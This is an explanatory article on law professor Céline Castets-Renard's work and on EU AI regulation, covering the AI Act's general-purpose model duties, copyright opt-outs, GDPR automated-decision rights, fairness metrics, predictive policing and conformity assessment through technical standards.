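# Céline Castets-Renard on EU AI law, transparency and copyright for general-purpose AI

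## Castets-Renard's career and the EU rules she works on

Céline Castets-Renard is a law professor at the University of Ottawa who studies how the European Union and Canada regulate artificial intelligence. In 2024 the European Commission's AI Office named her vice-chair of a working group on transparency and copyright. The group drafted part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that AI companies can use to show that they comply with EU law. The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include large language models.

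By then she had been criticising EU law as a scholar for several years. She had argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people too little protection against automated decisions about them, and that companies should have to prove an AI system is lawful before selling it. Readers can compare these arguments with the text she later helped draft, which Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed.

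### From Toulouse to Ottawa

Castets-Renard came to AI through private law and intellectual property. According to the University of Ottawa's *Céline Castets-Renard*, she became a lecturer in private law at the Université Toulouse Capitole in 2002, published one of the first French books on internet law in 2009, and became a professor at Toulouse in 2012. In 2015, the Institut Universitaire de France appointed her a junior member for five years. She spent part of that time doing research in the United States, first at Fordham Law School as a Fulbright scholar and then at Yale. She moved to Ottawa in July 2019 and took up a university research chair on accountable AI in January 2020.

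She also kept working in Toulouse, where she holds a chair at the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI). The chair was originally called "Law, Accountability and Social Trust in AI", and its team includes lawyers, computer scientists and mathematicians. One of her co-chairs, Laurent Risser, works on detecting and correcting bias in algorithms. According to ANITI, the chair aims to move beyond ethical principles to concrete legal requirements, and to design tools that check whether a system meets them. Its partners have included the French gendarmerie and the Toulouse cancer centre.

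In 2024 she received a Tier 1 Canada Research Chair in International and Comparative Law of Artificial Intelligence, a seven-year post renewable once. According to the University of Ottawa's *Where AI meets law*, her programme starts with a database of the risks that AI creates. She will then compare how different countries regulate those risks, and test the rules in case studies of individuals and companies. The comparison had already begun in Castets-Renard and Eynard's *Artificial intelligence law* (2023), a 969-page collection on whether AI needs one general law or separate rules for each sector.

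Her earlier book, *Droit du marché unique numérique et intelligence artificielle*, explains where she places AI within EU law. Bruylant published the 388-page French textbook in October 2020. It covers the digital single market, the Commission's 2015 plan to let digital goods and services move freely between member states. In her summary of the book, Castets-Renard argues that the plan does much more than extend the ordinary internal market online, because it also regulates content, the technologies people use to trade and the underlying infrastructure. She says digital technology has become the EU's preferred tool for completing the internal market because it removes barriers at borders. Smart contracts, driverless cars and connected health devices carry large economic stakes, and she holds that the EU must adopt rules that encourage innovation and competition in them. She also sees a will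 to protect fundamental rights in the EU's choices, and calls the GDPR the "quintessence" of this approach. In the book, she looks for a coherent concept behind the many separate legal texts.

This account treats AI as part of EU market law. The Commission took the same approach six months later, in April 2021, when it proposed the AI Act. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the single market works, and many of its duties apply when a company places a product on that market. A drawback is that market law mostly regulates the companies that sell things and gives few rights to the people whom an AI system assesses or whose books and pictures were used to train it.

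### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it regulates AI systems according to their use, with stricter rules for more dangerous uses.

The European Commission's web page *AI Act* lists nine banned uses of AI, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

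The next category is high-risk systems, whose use can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Their providers (the companies or bodies that develop a system and place it on the market) have the strictest duties short of a ban, and must assess whether a system conforms to the Act before they sell it. This part of the law is the closest to Castets-Renard's case for checks before sale, but it does not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act by adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.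 The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

A lighter set of transparency duties, in Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026. Users must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies must also label deepfakes and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. A separate code of practice, with more than 180 signatories, covers the marking and labelling. In the code that Castets-Renard worked on, "transparency" instead refers to what a company discloses about how it built and tested a model.

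That kind of transparency falls under Chapter V of the Act, which covers general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter. Legislators added it after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, because a system of grading uses is hard to apply to a model with no fixed use. The law can rank a CV-sorting tool by its single purpose, but a large language model may end up in a CV sorter, a tutoring service and a search engine at once. The companies that build those products depend on the model's developer for information about it, so Chapter V puts duties directly on the model's provider.

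All providers of general-purpose models share a basic set of duties. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act treats as carrying "systemic risk", must also notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Castets-Renard's working group dealt only with the basic duties.

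These duties also apply when a company builds its model into a system that it offers to others, because the model then counts as on the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes a narrow exception, which applies only if the company uses the model solely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model carries no systemic risk.

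### The four duties in Article 53

The basic duties are in Article 53(1), points (a) to (d). The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

Point (a) requires the provider to keep up-to-date technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The provider must give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request, but the public has no right to see it. An annex to the Act sets the minimum content, which includes the model's architecture and energy use, the origin of its training data, and the computing power used to train it.

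Point (b) requires the provider to give information to downstream developers, the companies that build the model into their own systems. These companies need to understand what the model can and cannot do, partly because they have legal duties of their own. For example, a firm that turns a language model into a hiring tool would struggle to document the tool without information about the model. The provider may still protect its trade secrets and intellectual property.

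Point (c), the copyright duty, requires a provider to have and carry out a policy to comply with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must "identify and comply with" statements by rightsholders that they do not want their works mined for data, using state-of-the-art technology where needed. National courts still decide whether a company infringed copyright in a particular novel or photograph. According to the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), the AI Office will not check training data work by work.

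Point (d) requires the provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office. This is the only one of the four duties that expressly requires a public document. The summary could help an author or a news publisher find out whether a company is likely to have used their work. How much it helps depends on what "sufficiently detailed" means, which the article does not define.

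Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties in points (a) and (b) if they publish the model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training), its architecture and information on its use, and the model poses no systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the public summary. The distinction makes sense because releasing a model openly gives developers much of the information they need, but does not help writers whose books were used to train it.

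### Text and data mining, and how to opt out

The copyright duty depends on the 2019 Copyright Directive (Directive (EU) 2019/790). To train a model, a company copies very large numbers of texts and images, and copying a protected work normally requires the rightsholder's permission. The directive makes exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns and other information.

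One exception, in Article 3, covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research. Rightsholders cannot opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, companies included, and for any purpose. It permits copying without permission or payment on these conditions:

- the miner has lawful access to the work, for instance because it is openly available online or the miner has a subscription;
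- the miner keeps the copies only as long as the mining requires;
- the rightsholder has not expressly reserved the right to mine the work.

Rightsholders opt out by reserving their rights. For content on the open internet, Article 4(3) refers to "machine-readable means", so that a crawler, a program that collects web pages, can detect the reservation. The directive's recitals mention metadata and a website's terms and conditions. Many publishers use robots.txt, a file on a website that tells crawlers which pages they may not visit. For works outside the open internet, rightsholders can use a contract or a unilateral declaration.

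The default favours the companies that copy. If a photographer does nothing, a company may mine her pictures for free. To opt out, she has to know about the exception and find a workable technical signal before the copying starts, which large publishers can manage more easily than individual artists. She can put a signal on her own website but not on the copies of her pictures that other people have posted elsewhere. Lawyers also dispute whether training generative models counts as text and data mining.

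Before the AI Act, a rightsholder whose opt-out a company ignored could sue for infringement in a national court, if she discovered the copying and could afford the case. Article 53(1)(c) adds a public duty to that private claim. A company with no serious method for detecting opt-outs also breaches the AI Act, and the AI Office can act without waiting for anyone to sue. According to the Act's recitals, the duty covers every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model.

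### What signing a code does in law

Article 53 does not specify which opt-out signals a crawler has to respect or what a copyright policy should contain. The Act leaves such detail to codes of practice and, later, to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission had not yet requested one when the General-Purpose AI Code came out on 10 July 2025.

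A code gives a provider less protection than a standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Following a code helps a company show that it complies but creates no such presumption, and the AI Office can still find on the facts that a signatory has broken the law.

A code also needs official endorsement before anyone can benefit from it. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, found the General-Purpose AI Code adequate in August 2025. The Act as adopted in 2024 also let the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by a formal decision. *Article 56* (2026), the amended provision as reproduced by the company Holistic AI, no longer includes that power. Under that text, the Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

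Companies are free not to sign the code, but the four duties still bind them, and they must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The AI developer xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and says it may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

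### When the duties began to bind

The general-purpose duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by that date, the Act as adopted gave providers until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could not enforce the duties during the first year, so a provider that ignored them broke the law but risked no EU fine.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to correct problems. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, the percentage sets the limit, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

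The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers before the EU authorities, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that supervision had been "very cooperative" until then. The AI Office now expects providers to have drafted their documentation, and either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

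## Rights against automated decisions, and why she found them too weak

Because the AI Act mostly regulates companies, people who want to challenge an automated decision about them rely mainly on the GDPR, especially Article 22. This article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Typical examples are the automatic rejection of an online loan application, or of a job applicant's CV before anyone reads it.

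Castets-Renard (2019), in *Accountability of Algorithms in the GDPR and Beyond*, argues that the European rules are "too weak and too diverse" to protect people. She accepts that algorithms can be cheaper and more accurate than human judgement, and that a credit score calculated from payment records may be less biased than a person's opinion. But she objects that people cannot find out how a system reached its result, and so cannot show that it discriminated against them.

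### The gaps in Article 22

The word "solely" takes many decisions outside Article 22. If software scores a loan applicant and an employee approves the result, the article may not apply. To prevent abuse of this gap, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, said in its 2018 GDPR guidelines that human involvement counts only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision. Castets-Renard doubted that this would be enough, because a company can easily pretend that a person decided, and even a conscientious employee finds it hard to depart from the machine's suggestion and justify doing so.

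Article 22 also allows fully automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. These exceptions cover much of ordinary life, because loans, tenancies and insurance policies are all contracts. She had made the same point a year earlier with three mathematicians in *L'IA du Quotidien peut elle être Éthique?* (Besse, Castets-Renard and colleagues, 2018). They added that websites treat use of a service as acceptance of its terms, and that few people who click "agree" understand the processing they are agreeing to. The contract exception is narrower on paper, because the Working Party held that automation is not "necessary" if a less intrusive method would do. That limit only helps if regulators enforce it.

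A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Castets-Renard thought these safeguards could be ineffective. The human reviewer may understand the system no better than the applicant does, since it may combine other companies' data with a model somebody else trained. The right to contest also does not include a right to have a human redo the decision, so the company could run the software again. She saw more promise in the UK's 2018 Data Protection Act, which let people ask for reconsideration or for a new decision that was not solely automated, but she noted that this would not remove bias from the original system.

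### The dispute over a right to an explanation

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. A right to "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, and recitals guide interpretation but do not create rights. Castets-Renard concluded that a rejected applicant could demand a general description of the system but not the reasons for the rejection. She thought it too early to say whether the EU Court of Justice would read the recital into the binding text.

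She also expected trade secrets to limit what companies disclose. The GDPR requires companies to respect intellectual property but has no rule for reconciling it with transparency, and she thought intellectual property would take precedence if the two conflicted. The Working Party disagreed and wrote that a company could not use trade secrets as an excuse to refuse information, but its guidelines were not binding.

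Other scholars were divided. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of a specific decision, only a limited right to learn how a system works in general. They relied partly on the drafting history, since legislators had considered putting a right to an explanation in the binding articles but left it in the recital. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is "meaningful" only if a person can use it to exercise her rights. A loan applicant who learns only that the lender uses machine learning cannot spot an error in her file or contest the result. They read Articles 13 to 15 as already containing a right to an explanation, whatever one calls it. Margot Kaminski reached a similar conclusion in 2019 by reading the articles together with the recital and the Working Party's guidelines. She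 argued that companies would in practice follow guidance from the authorities that enforce the law.

Castets-Renard's reading of the text was closer to that of Wachter and her colleagues. But she did not think the question was the most important one about the GDPR, because applicants who understand why they were rejected still cannot tell whether the system rejects people like them more often.

### Different rules in France and Germany

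Her other complaint was that the GDPR lets each member state authorise automated decisions in its own way. France used this freedom for public administration. A law of June 2018 allows authorities to make individual decisions by algorithm alone, and the Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, upheld it in decision 2018-765 DC. The conditions are strict:

- the authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm, and describe the algorithm's main characteristics on request;
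- the system may not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin;
- the person can appeal, and the authority may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone;
- the authority must control the system well enough to explain, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the system to that person.

The Council also held that an authority may not let an algorithm decide alone if the authority cannot disclose how it works without breaching a legally protected secret, or if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. Castets-Renard welcomed the ruling as a way to reconcile secrecy with accountability. She took it to exclude machine learning, but its wording is narrower. A model that an authority trains once, checks and then freezes does not revise its own rules, although the authority would still have to explain each result.

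Germany's 2017 act, by contrast, lets insurers automate a decision if they grant the customer's request or apply binding fee rules for medical treatment. In criminal matters, France bars courts from basing a decision on an automated assessment of someone's personality, while Germany permits fully automated decisions wherever a law authorises them.

Castets-Renard feared that such differences between member states would confuse companies, distort competition and leave people with unequal protection. Her examples support this best for public authorities and insurers. The contract and consent exceptions apply in every member state, so an online lender that relies on them faces much the same rule across the EU.

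### What later law has changed

Since then, two rulings of the EU Court of Justice have answered important parts of her critique. In SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023), a bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also treated the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not people invoke it.

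This makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another sign the decision. But the article still covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a loan officer who really weighs the score against other evidence is making a human decision. National courts must decide how much reliance on a score is "strong".

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that Article 15 entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Giving her a complex formula is not enough, because she could not understand it. Showing how the result would have changed if her data had been different may be enough. Besse and colleagues had suggested much the same in 2018, with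 the example of telling a borrower what income would have secured the loan.

The Court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not rule out access in advance. Selbst and Powles's reading has therefore largely prevailed, and Castets-Renard's statement that the GDPR gives no right to an individual explanation is out of date. Her criticism of the human reviewer still stands, since neither ruling gives people a right to a fresh decision by someone who understands the system.

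Article 86 of the AI Act reaches beyond "solely" automated decisions. It covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a human takes the final step. The affected person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, but only decisions that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not include a right to human review. It will probably matter little before December 2027, when the rules for those uses start to apply.

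In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR to recast Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. Under the draft, a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. People would keep the rights to obtain human intervention and contest the decision, but the change would widen an exception that Castets-Renard already considered too broad and weaken the limit the Working Party had placed on it.

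### "Loyauté" and how to measure discrimination

Someone has to compare many decisions to find out whether a system treats groups differently, because explaining one rejection does not reveal this. Such comparisons were the subject of the 2018 paper, which Castets-Renard wrote with the mathematicians Philippe Besse, Aurélien Garivier and Jean-Michel Loubes. The paper deals with the "loyauté" of algorithms, a French legal term that means roughly fair dealing. A decision is "loyale" if it does not depend on a person's membership of a protected minority or on sensitive information about them, whether the system has that information explicitly or infers it from other data.

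A bank can delete ethnic origin from its records but may still be able to infer it from shopping habits and location data. Deleting the information also makes discrimination harder to detect, because an auditor can no longer compare ethnic groups.

Besse and colleagues describe one test for discrimination against individuals, which resembles sending employers two CVs that are identical except for the name. An auditor changes only the sensitive attribute in each file, say from female to male, and runs the algorithm again. Anyone whose result changes has suffered discrimination, even if very few people are affected.

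For groups, they concentrate on the disparate-impact ratio, a measure from US law. It divides the protected group's rate of favourable decisions by the rate for everyone else:

*disparate impact = P(favourable decision | protected group) ÷ P(favourable decision | others)*

If a hypothetical company accepts 300 of 1,000 female applicants (30 percent) and 500 of 1,000 male applicants (50 percent), the ratio of the acceptance rates is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. By a rule of thumb that goes back to California in 1971, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. To reach 0.8 without accepting fewer men, the company would have to accept 400 of the women. In the United States, an employer with a low ratio can still defend its criteria by showing that they serve a real business need. Accepting three of ten women and five of ten men also gives 0.6, but with so few applicants that could easily be chance, so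 the mathematicians in the group developed a way to calculate a margin of error for the ratio.

The paper contrasts this with France and the EU, where it says the law recognises only discrimination against individuals. That is an overstatement, because EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral criterion disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, as Meding (2025) explains in *It's complicated*. The EU's Race Equality Directive has covered indirect discrimination since 2000. European law has no agreed numerical threshold like 0.8.

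Even when fairness is measured numerically, a system can pass one test and fail another. Besse and colleagues use the example of COMPAS, American software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received high risk scores far more often than white defendants. The developer replied that the overall error rate was similar for both groups, at around 30 to 40 percent.

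The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why such disputes have no clean solution. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend and 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, the software marks 60 percent of the reoffenders as high-risk, and 60 percent of the people it marks do reoffend. It then marks 50 people in group A, 20 of them wrongly, and 20 people in group B, 8 of them wrongly. So it marks 20 of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend (40 percent), but only 8 of the 80 in group B (10 percent). The marks are equally reliable in both groups, yet people who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be marked if they are in group A. Unless the predictions are perfect, no adjustment can equalise all these rates while the groups reoffend at different rates.

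Making a system fairer can also make it less accurate. Engineers can alter the training data so that it reveals less about a sensitive attribute, but this removes some information that helped the system predict. Accuracy can also conflict with explanation. A formula with a few weights is easy to explain to a borrower, while a network with millions of parameters may predict better but remain opaque. The authors suggest that the right balance depends on the field, since a patient has a stronger claim to an explanation than the target of an advert. They add that the law does not require anyone to publish how often a system is wrong, and suggest that it should, as with the margins of error in opinion polls.

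### Predictive policing and facial recognition

A wrong prediction does a person more harm when the police act on it. In *Human Rights and Algorithmic Impact Assessment for Predictive Policing*, Castets-Renard (2021) examines software that predicts where crimes will happen or who will be involved. One product, PredPol, divided a city into cells and used past crime reports, arrests and emergency calls to direct police patrols.

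She worries most that these records reflect where officers went in the past. In New York, Black and Hispanic people made up 83 percent of those stopped between 2004 and 2012, under a policy that a court later found unconstitutional. Software that learns from such records sends officers back to the same neighbourhoods, where they record more crime, and this seems to confirm the forecast. Her 2019 article cites an experiment by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who trained PredPol's algorithm on drug arrests. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the arrests were concentrated in non-white areas, and the algorithm directed police there. She also sees threats to privacy, liberty, the presumption of innocence and the right to a fair trial, since a defendant cannot challenge a secret method.

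Shrinking budgets after 2007 gave police departments a reason to buy these tools, which were supposed to help them put fewer officers where they were most needed. After protests over police violence, some also hoped that software would be more objective than officers' instincts. PredPol's founders responded to accusations of bias by stressing that they audited their data. But there was little evidence that the forecasts worked. Castets-Renard found that they mostly pointed to areas experienced officers already knew. Kent Police in England, the first European force to use PredPol, dropped it in 2018 after failing to show that it had reduced crime.

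She proposes an impact assessment before a police force deploys such a system, modelled on Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Under it, federal departments answer a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels. Castets-Renard would put predictive policing at level three or higher. The police would then have to publish information about the system and its data, give meaningful explanations, test the data for bias, monitor the results and leave the final decision to a human. The Canadian directive does not cover criminal justice, so she wants the EU to adopt a similar tool and apply it to police. She concedes that the questionnaire does not require proof that a system works.

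She has argued for legal limits on facial recognition more than for a complete ban. In February 2021 she joined a panel on a report comparing the rules for police use of the technology in Canada, the United States and Europe (announced in *AI and Surveillance Conference*, 2021). In December 2023 a Canadian MP, Sébastien Lemire, asked her in committee about a radio interview in which, as he understood it, she had warned that facial recognition could endanger the presumption of innocence (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #101 for Industry, Science and Technology*).

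She replied that Canada had no legal framework for police use, although forces including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had already used the technology, according to openparliament.ca. She thought it naive to expect police not to use a tool that could help their investigations, though some people fear that a law would legitimise its use. She wanted a law based on necessity and proportionality. It would restrict the technology to certain places, times and serious investigations, and require permission from a judge or an administrative authority.

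Canada's privacy commissioner said in 2021 that facial recognition can help solve crimes and find missing persons, and he opposed a complete ban, openparliament.ca reports. In December 2025, a British minister defended it in the House of Lords as a valuable use of resources to prevent crime, according to Westminster Brief's *Facial Recognition Technology*. Another member objected that police should not extend its use without an Act of Parliament, however useful it is. The AI Act has banned some police uses in the EU since February 2025.

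### The remedies she proposed in 2019

Castets-Renard ended her 2019 article by proposing ways to improve algorithmic systems rather than abolish them. She wanted organisations to disclose that they use a system, why they use it, which data went into it and how well it performs. She did not ask them to publish source code, because most people could not understand it and it may soon change. She also suggested extending the French approach to companies, so that they could not use certain kinds of algorithm if they could not explain the results.

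She wanted researchers or public regulators to be able to audit systems for discrimination, a subject she returned to with Besse in a 2022 paper on certification. An audit can compare a system's results across groups without revealing its code, so it addresses hidden bias better than an explanation to one person does. She also wanted a powerful regulator with strong penalties and a remit covering consumer and competition law, because she doubted that data protection authorities had the staff to examine complex systems.

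She called for explicit rules on when the people behind a system are liable for its results. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

Finally, she wanted a law on algorithmic decisions, separate from data protection law. The GDPR protects individuals through their personal data, but an algorithm can disadvantage a whole neighbourhood without identifying anyone who lives there. In the 2018 paper, she and her co-authors had still thought it premature to ask for new legislation, except perhaps a duty to publish error rates.

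## Checking AI before it is sold: the EU model and Canada's failed bill

When Castets-Renard gave a talk on AI law at the Université de Montréal in April 2024, the EU had agreed on the AI Act and Canada's Parliament was debating its own bill. In her view, hardly anyone still disputed the need to regulate AI, and the open question was how. In the published text of the talk, *L'intelligence artificielle (IA)*, Castets-Renard (2024) defends what she elsewhere calls ex ante accountability, meaning that a company must prove its AI system meets legal requirements before putting it on the market.

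Her main argument for checking AI before it is sold is that a law based on individual rights, such as data protection law, applies only after a company has deployed a system and it has harmed somebody. Such a law puts few duties on the company beforehand, and some harm cannot be repaired. An applicant rejected by a faulty hiring tool may win damages years later, but by then somebody else has the job. She adds that checks before sale also give companies legal certainty, because they know the rules before they launch a product.

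She also doubts that constitutional rights are enough on their own. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms binds governments, so a job applicant cannot invoke it against a private employer. The EU's own Charter ranks above ordinary legislation, but she thinks it gives little concrete protection until lawmakers turn its rights into specific duties for companies. This part of her case is weaker, because Canadian human rights statutes bind private employers, and the EU Court of Justice held in *Egenberger* (2018) that people can rely on the EU Charter's ban on discrimination in disputes with private organisations. But both routes usually start with a complaint after the event, which supports her point about timing.

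Castets-Renard concedes that checks before sale come from product safety law, such as the rules for medicines, and may not suit AI perfectly. A laboratory can test whether a kettle overheats, but unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool depends on the job, the other applicants and the employer's reasons for its criteria.

### How a hiring tool gets its CE mark

The AI Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. Articles 9 to 15 contain the main requirements for such a system and form the core of the assessment before sale, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). A company that wants to sell a CV-ranking tool would go through these steps:

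1. **Risk management.** The company identifies how the tool could harm applicants, for instance by marking down people who took parental leave. It reduces those risks and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
2. **Data and testing.** It checks its training data for bias and tests the tool's accuracy, robustness and security. The Act lets it use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias under strict conditions.
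3. **Documentation and design.** It writes a technical file, makes the tool keep logs, gives employers instructions and designs the tool so that a person can oversee it.
4. **Conformity assessment.** It checks the tool, the file and its own quality management against the Act.
5. **Declaration and marking.** It signs an EU declaration of conformity, registers the tool in an EU database and affixes the CE mark, which lets it sell the tool throughout the EU.

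The Act states many of these requirements in general terms. For example, it asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to cover ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. The presumption of conformity begins only once the EU publishes a reference to the finished standard in its Official Journal, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains.

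Companies may ignore the standards and prove compliance in another way, but Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, doubt that many will. Only companies that follow the standards are presumed to comply. In 2023, an Advocate General of the EU Court of Justice described departing from the standards as a commercial risk that no manufacturer would take.

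The CE mark also involves less outside control than buyers may assume. The hiring tool's maker carries out the whole assessment, and no public authority approves the tool. The Act requires an independent assessor, called a notified body, only in limited cases. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* points this out and argues for more independent oversight. Some biometric systems need a notified body, but their makers can usually avoid this by following harmonised standards. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the Act uses the assessment procedures of existing product laws. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, argue that the resulting classification of systems neglects risks specific to AI.

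Castets-Renard and the mathematician Philippe Besse examined this system in a 2022 paper, while the Act was still a proposal. The paper became a chapter, "Ex ante accountability in the AI Act", in the collection by Castets-Renard and Eynard. In the first half, they go through the requirements on data, errors, opacity and bias, and find that the proposal relies mainly on technical standards to protect fundamental rights. The second half covers documentation, certification by notified bodies and internal control, under a heading critical of the "predominance of standardization at the expense of fundamental rights".

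The hiring tool shows how such a gap could arise. Its maker could have clean data, good accuracy figures and a complete file without asking whether the law allows an employer to prefer applicants with no career breaks. In *Conformité européenne des systèmes d'IA*, a separate article on the statistics of compliance, Besse works through an example similar to a credit score and looks for the "least bad compromise" between accuracy, explanation and the risk of discrimination. Under the AI Act, the provider will often choose that compromise, guided by a standards committee.

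### Can a technical standard certify respect for rights?

Gornet and Maxwell take the criticism further, arguing that the CE mark cannot show that a product respects fundamental rights, because a violation depends on its context and only a judge can establish it. The EU has used the mark for decades to show that products are safe, but never before for this purpose.

Fairness is their main example. As in the COMPAS dispute, whether a system counts as fair depends on the measure chosen, including how errors are summarised. Suppose one face recognition system has an error rate of 5 percent in each of four ethnic groups, while another has 1 percent in three groups and 17 percent in the fourth. Both average 5 percent, so a standard based on averages would rate them equally. A standard based on the gap between the best and worst groups would rate the first as fairer, but Gornet and Maxwell warn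 that small changes in the test can change that gap a lot.

A standard would then have to set a pass mark. This is normal in product safety, where a door can be required to resist fire for 30 minutes. They argue that a pass mark for fairness would amount to an official level of tolerated discrimination, which no court could accept for every case. Companies could also stop improving a system once it was "fair enough", or choose whichever approved measure made the system look fairest.

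They also object to who makes these choices. Private associations write the standards, industry supplies much of the expertise, and the people AI systems assess have no real role. About a third of the publications of CEN, a European standards body, come from the international body ISO, where European consumer groups have no official right to take part. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. The public often has to pay to read one, although the EU Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the Commission must give two non-profit organisations access to four standards they had requested.

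Finally, the mark may mislead people. It appeared on breast implants that later proved seriously defective, and the Commission's guide to product rules describes it as an indicator of compliance, not proof.

Under the Act, the Commission can refuse to publish a standard and can write its own specifications if a standard neglects fundamental rights, though Gornet and Maxwell doubt that it has the staff to review standards thoroughly. The presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act, so a rejected job applicant can still sue under equality law, and a CE mark does not bind the judge who decides whether the employer discriminated.

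The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. Castets-Renard wants duties before sale because court action comes too late for many people. Gornet and Maxwell accept such duties, and cite her paper with Besse when they describe the Act's approach, but they deny that meeting a standard proves that a system respects rights. They would use standards to define methods, a common vocabulary and the figures a company must disclose, and leave regulators and judges to decide acceptable levels and trade-offs. Castets-Renard was later one of the two official examiners who reported on Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025).

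Researchers could test whether checks before sale protect job applicants, though no experiment can settle whether a committee may legitimately set a threshold for discrimination. Once the rules apply, they could run matched CVs through hiring tools and compare the results with those of older tools that nobody had to assess. They could also count how often courts find that a tool with a CE mark discriminated. Many such rulings against tools that met the standards would support Gornet and Maxwell, while a clear fall in discrimination would support Castets-Renard, even if the standards were imperfect.

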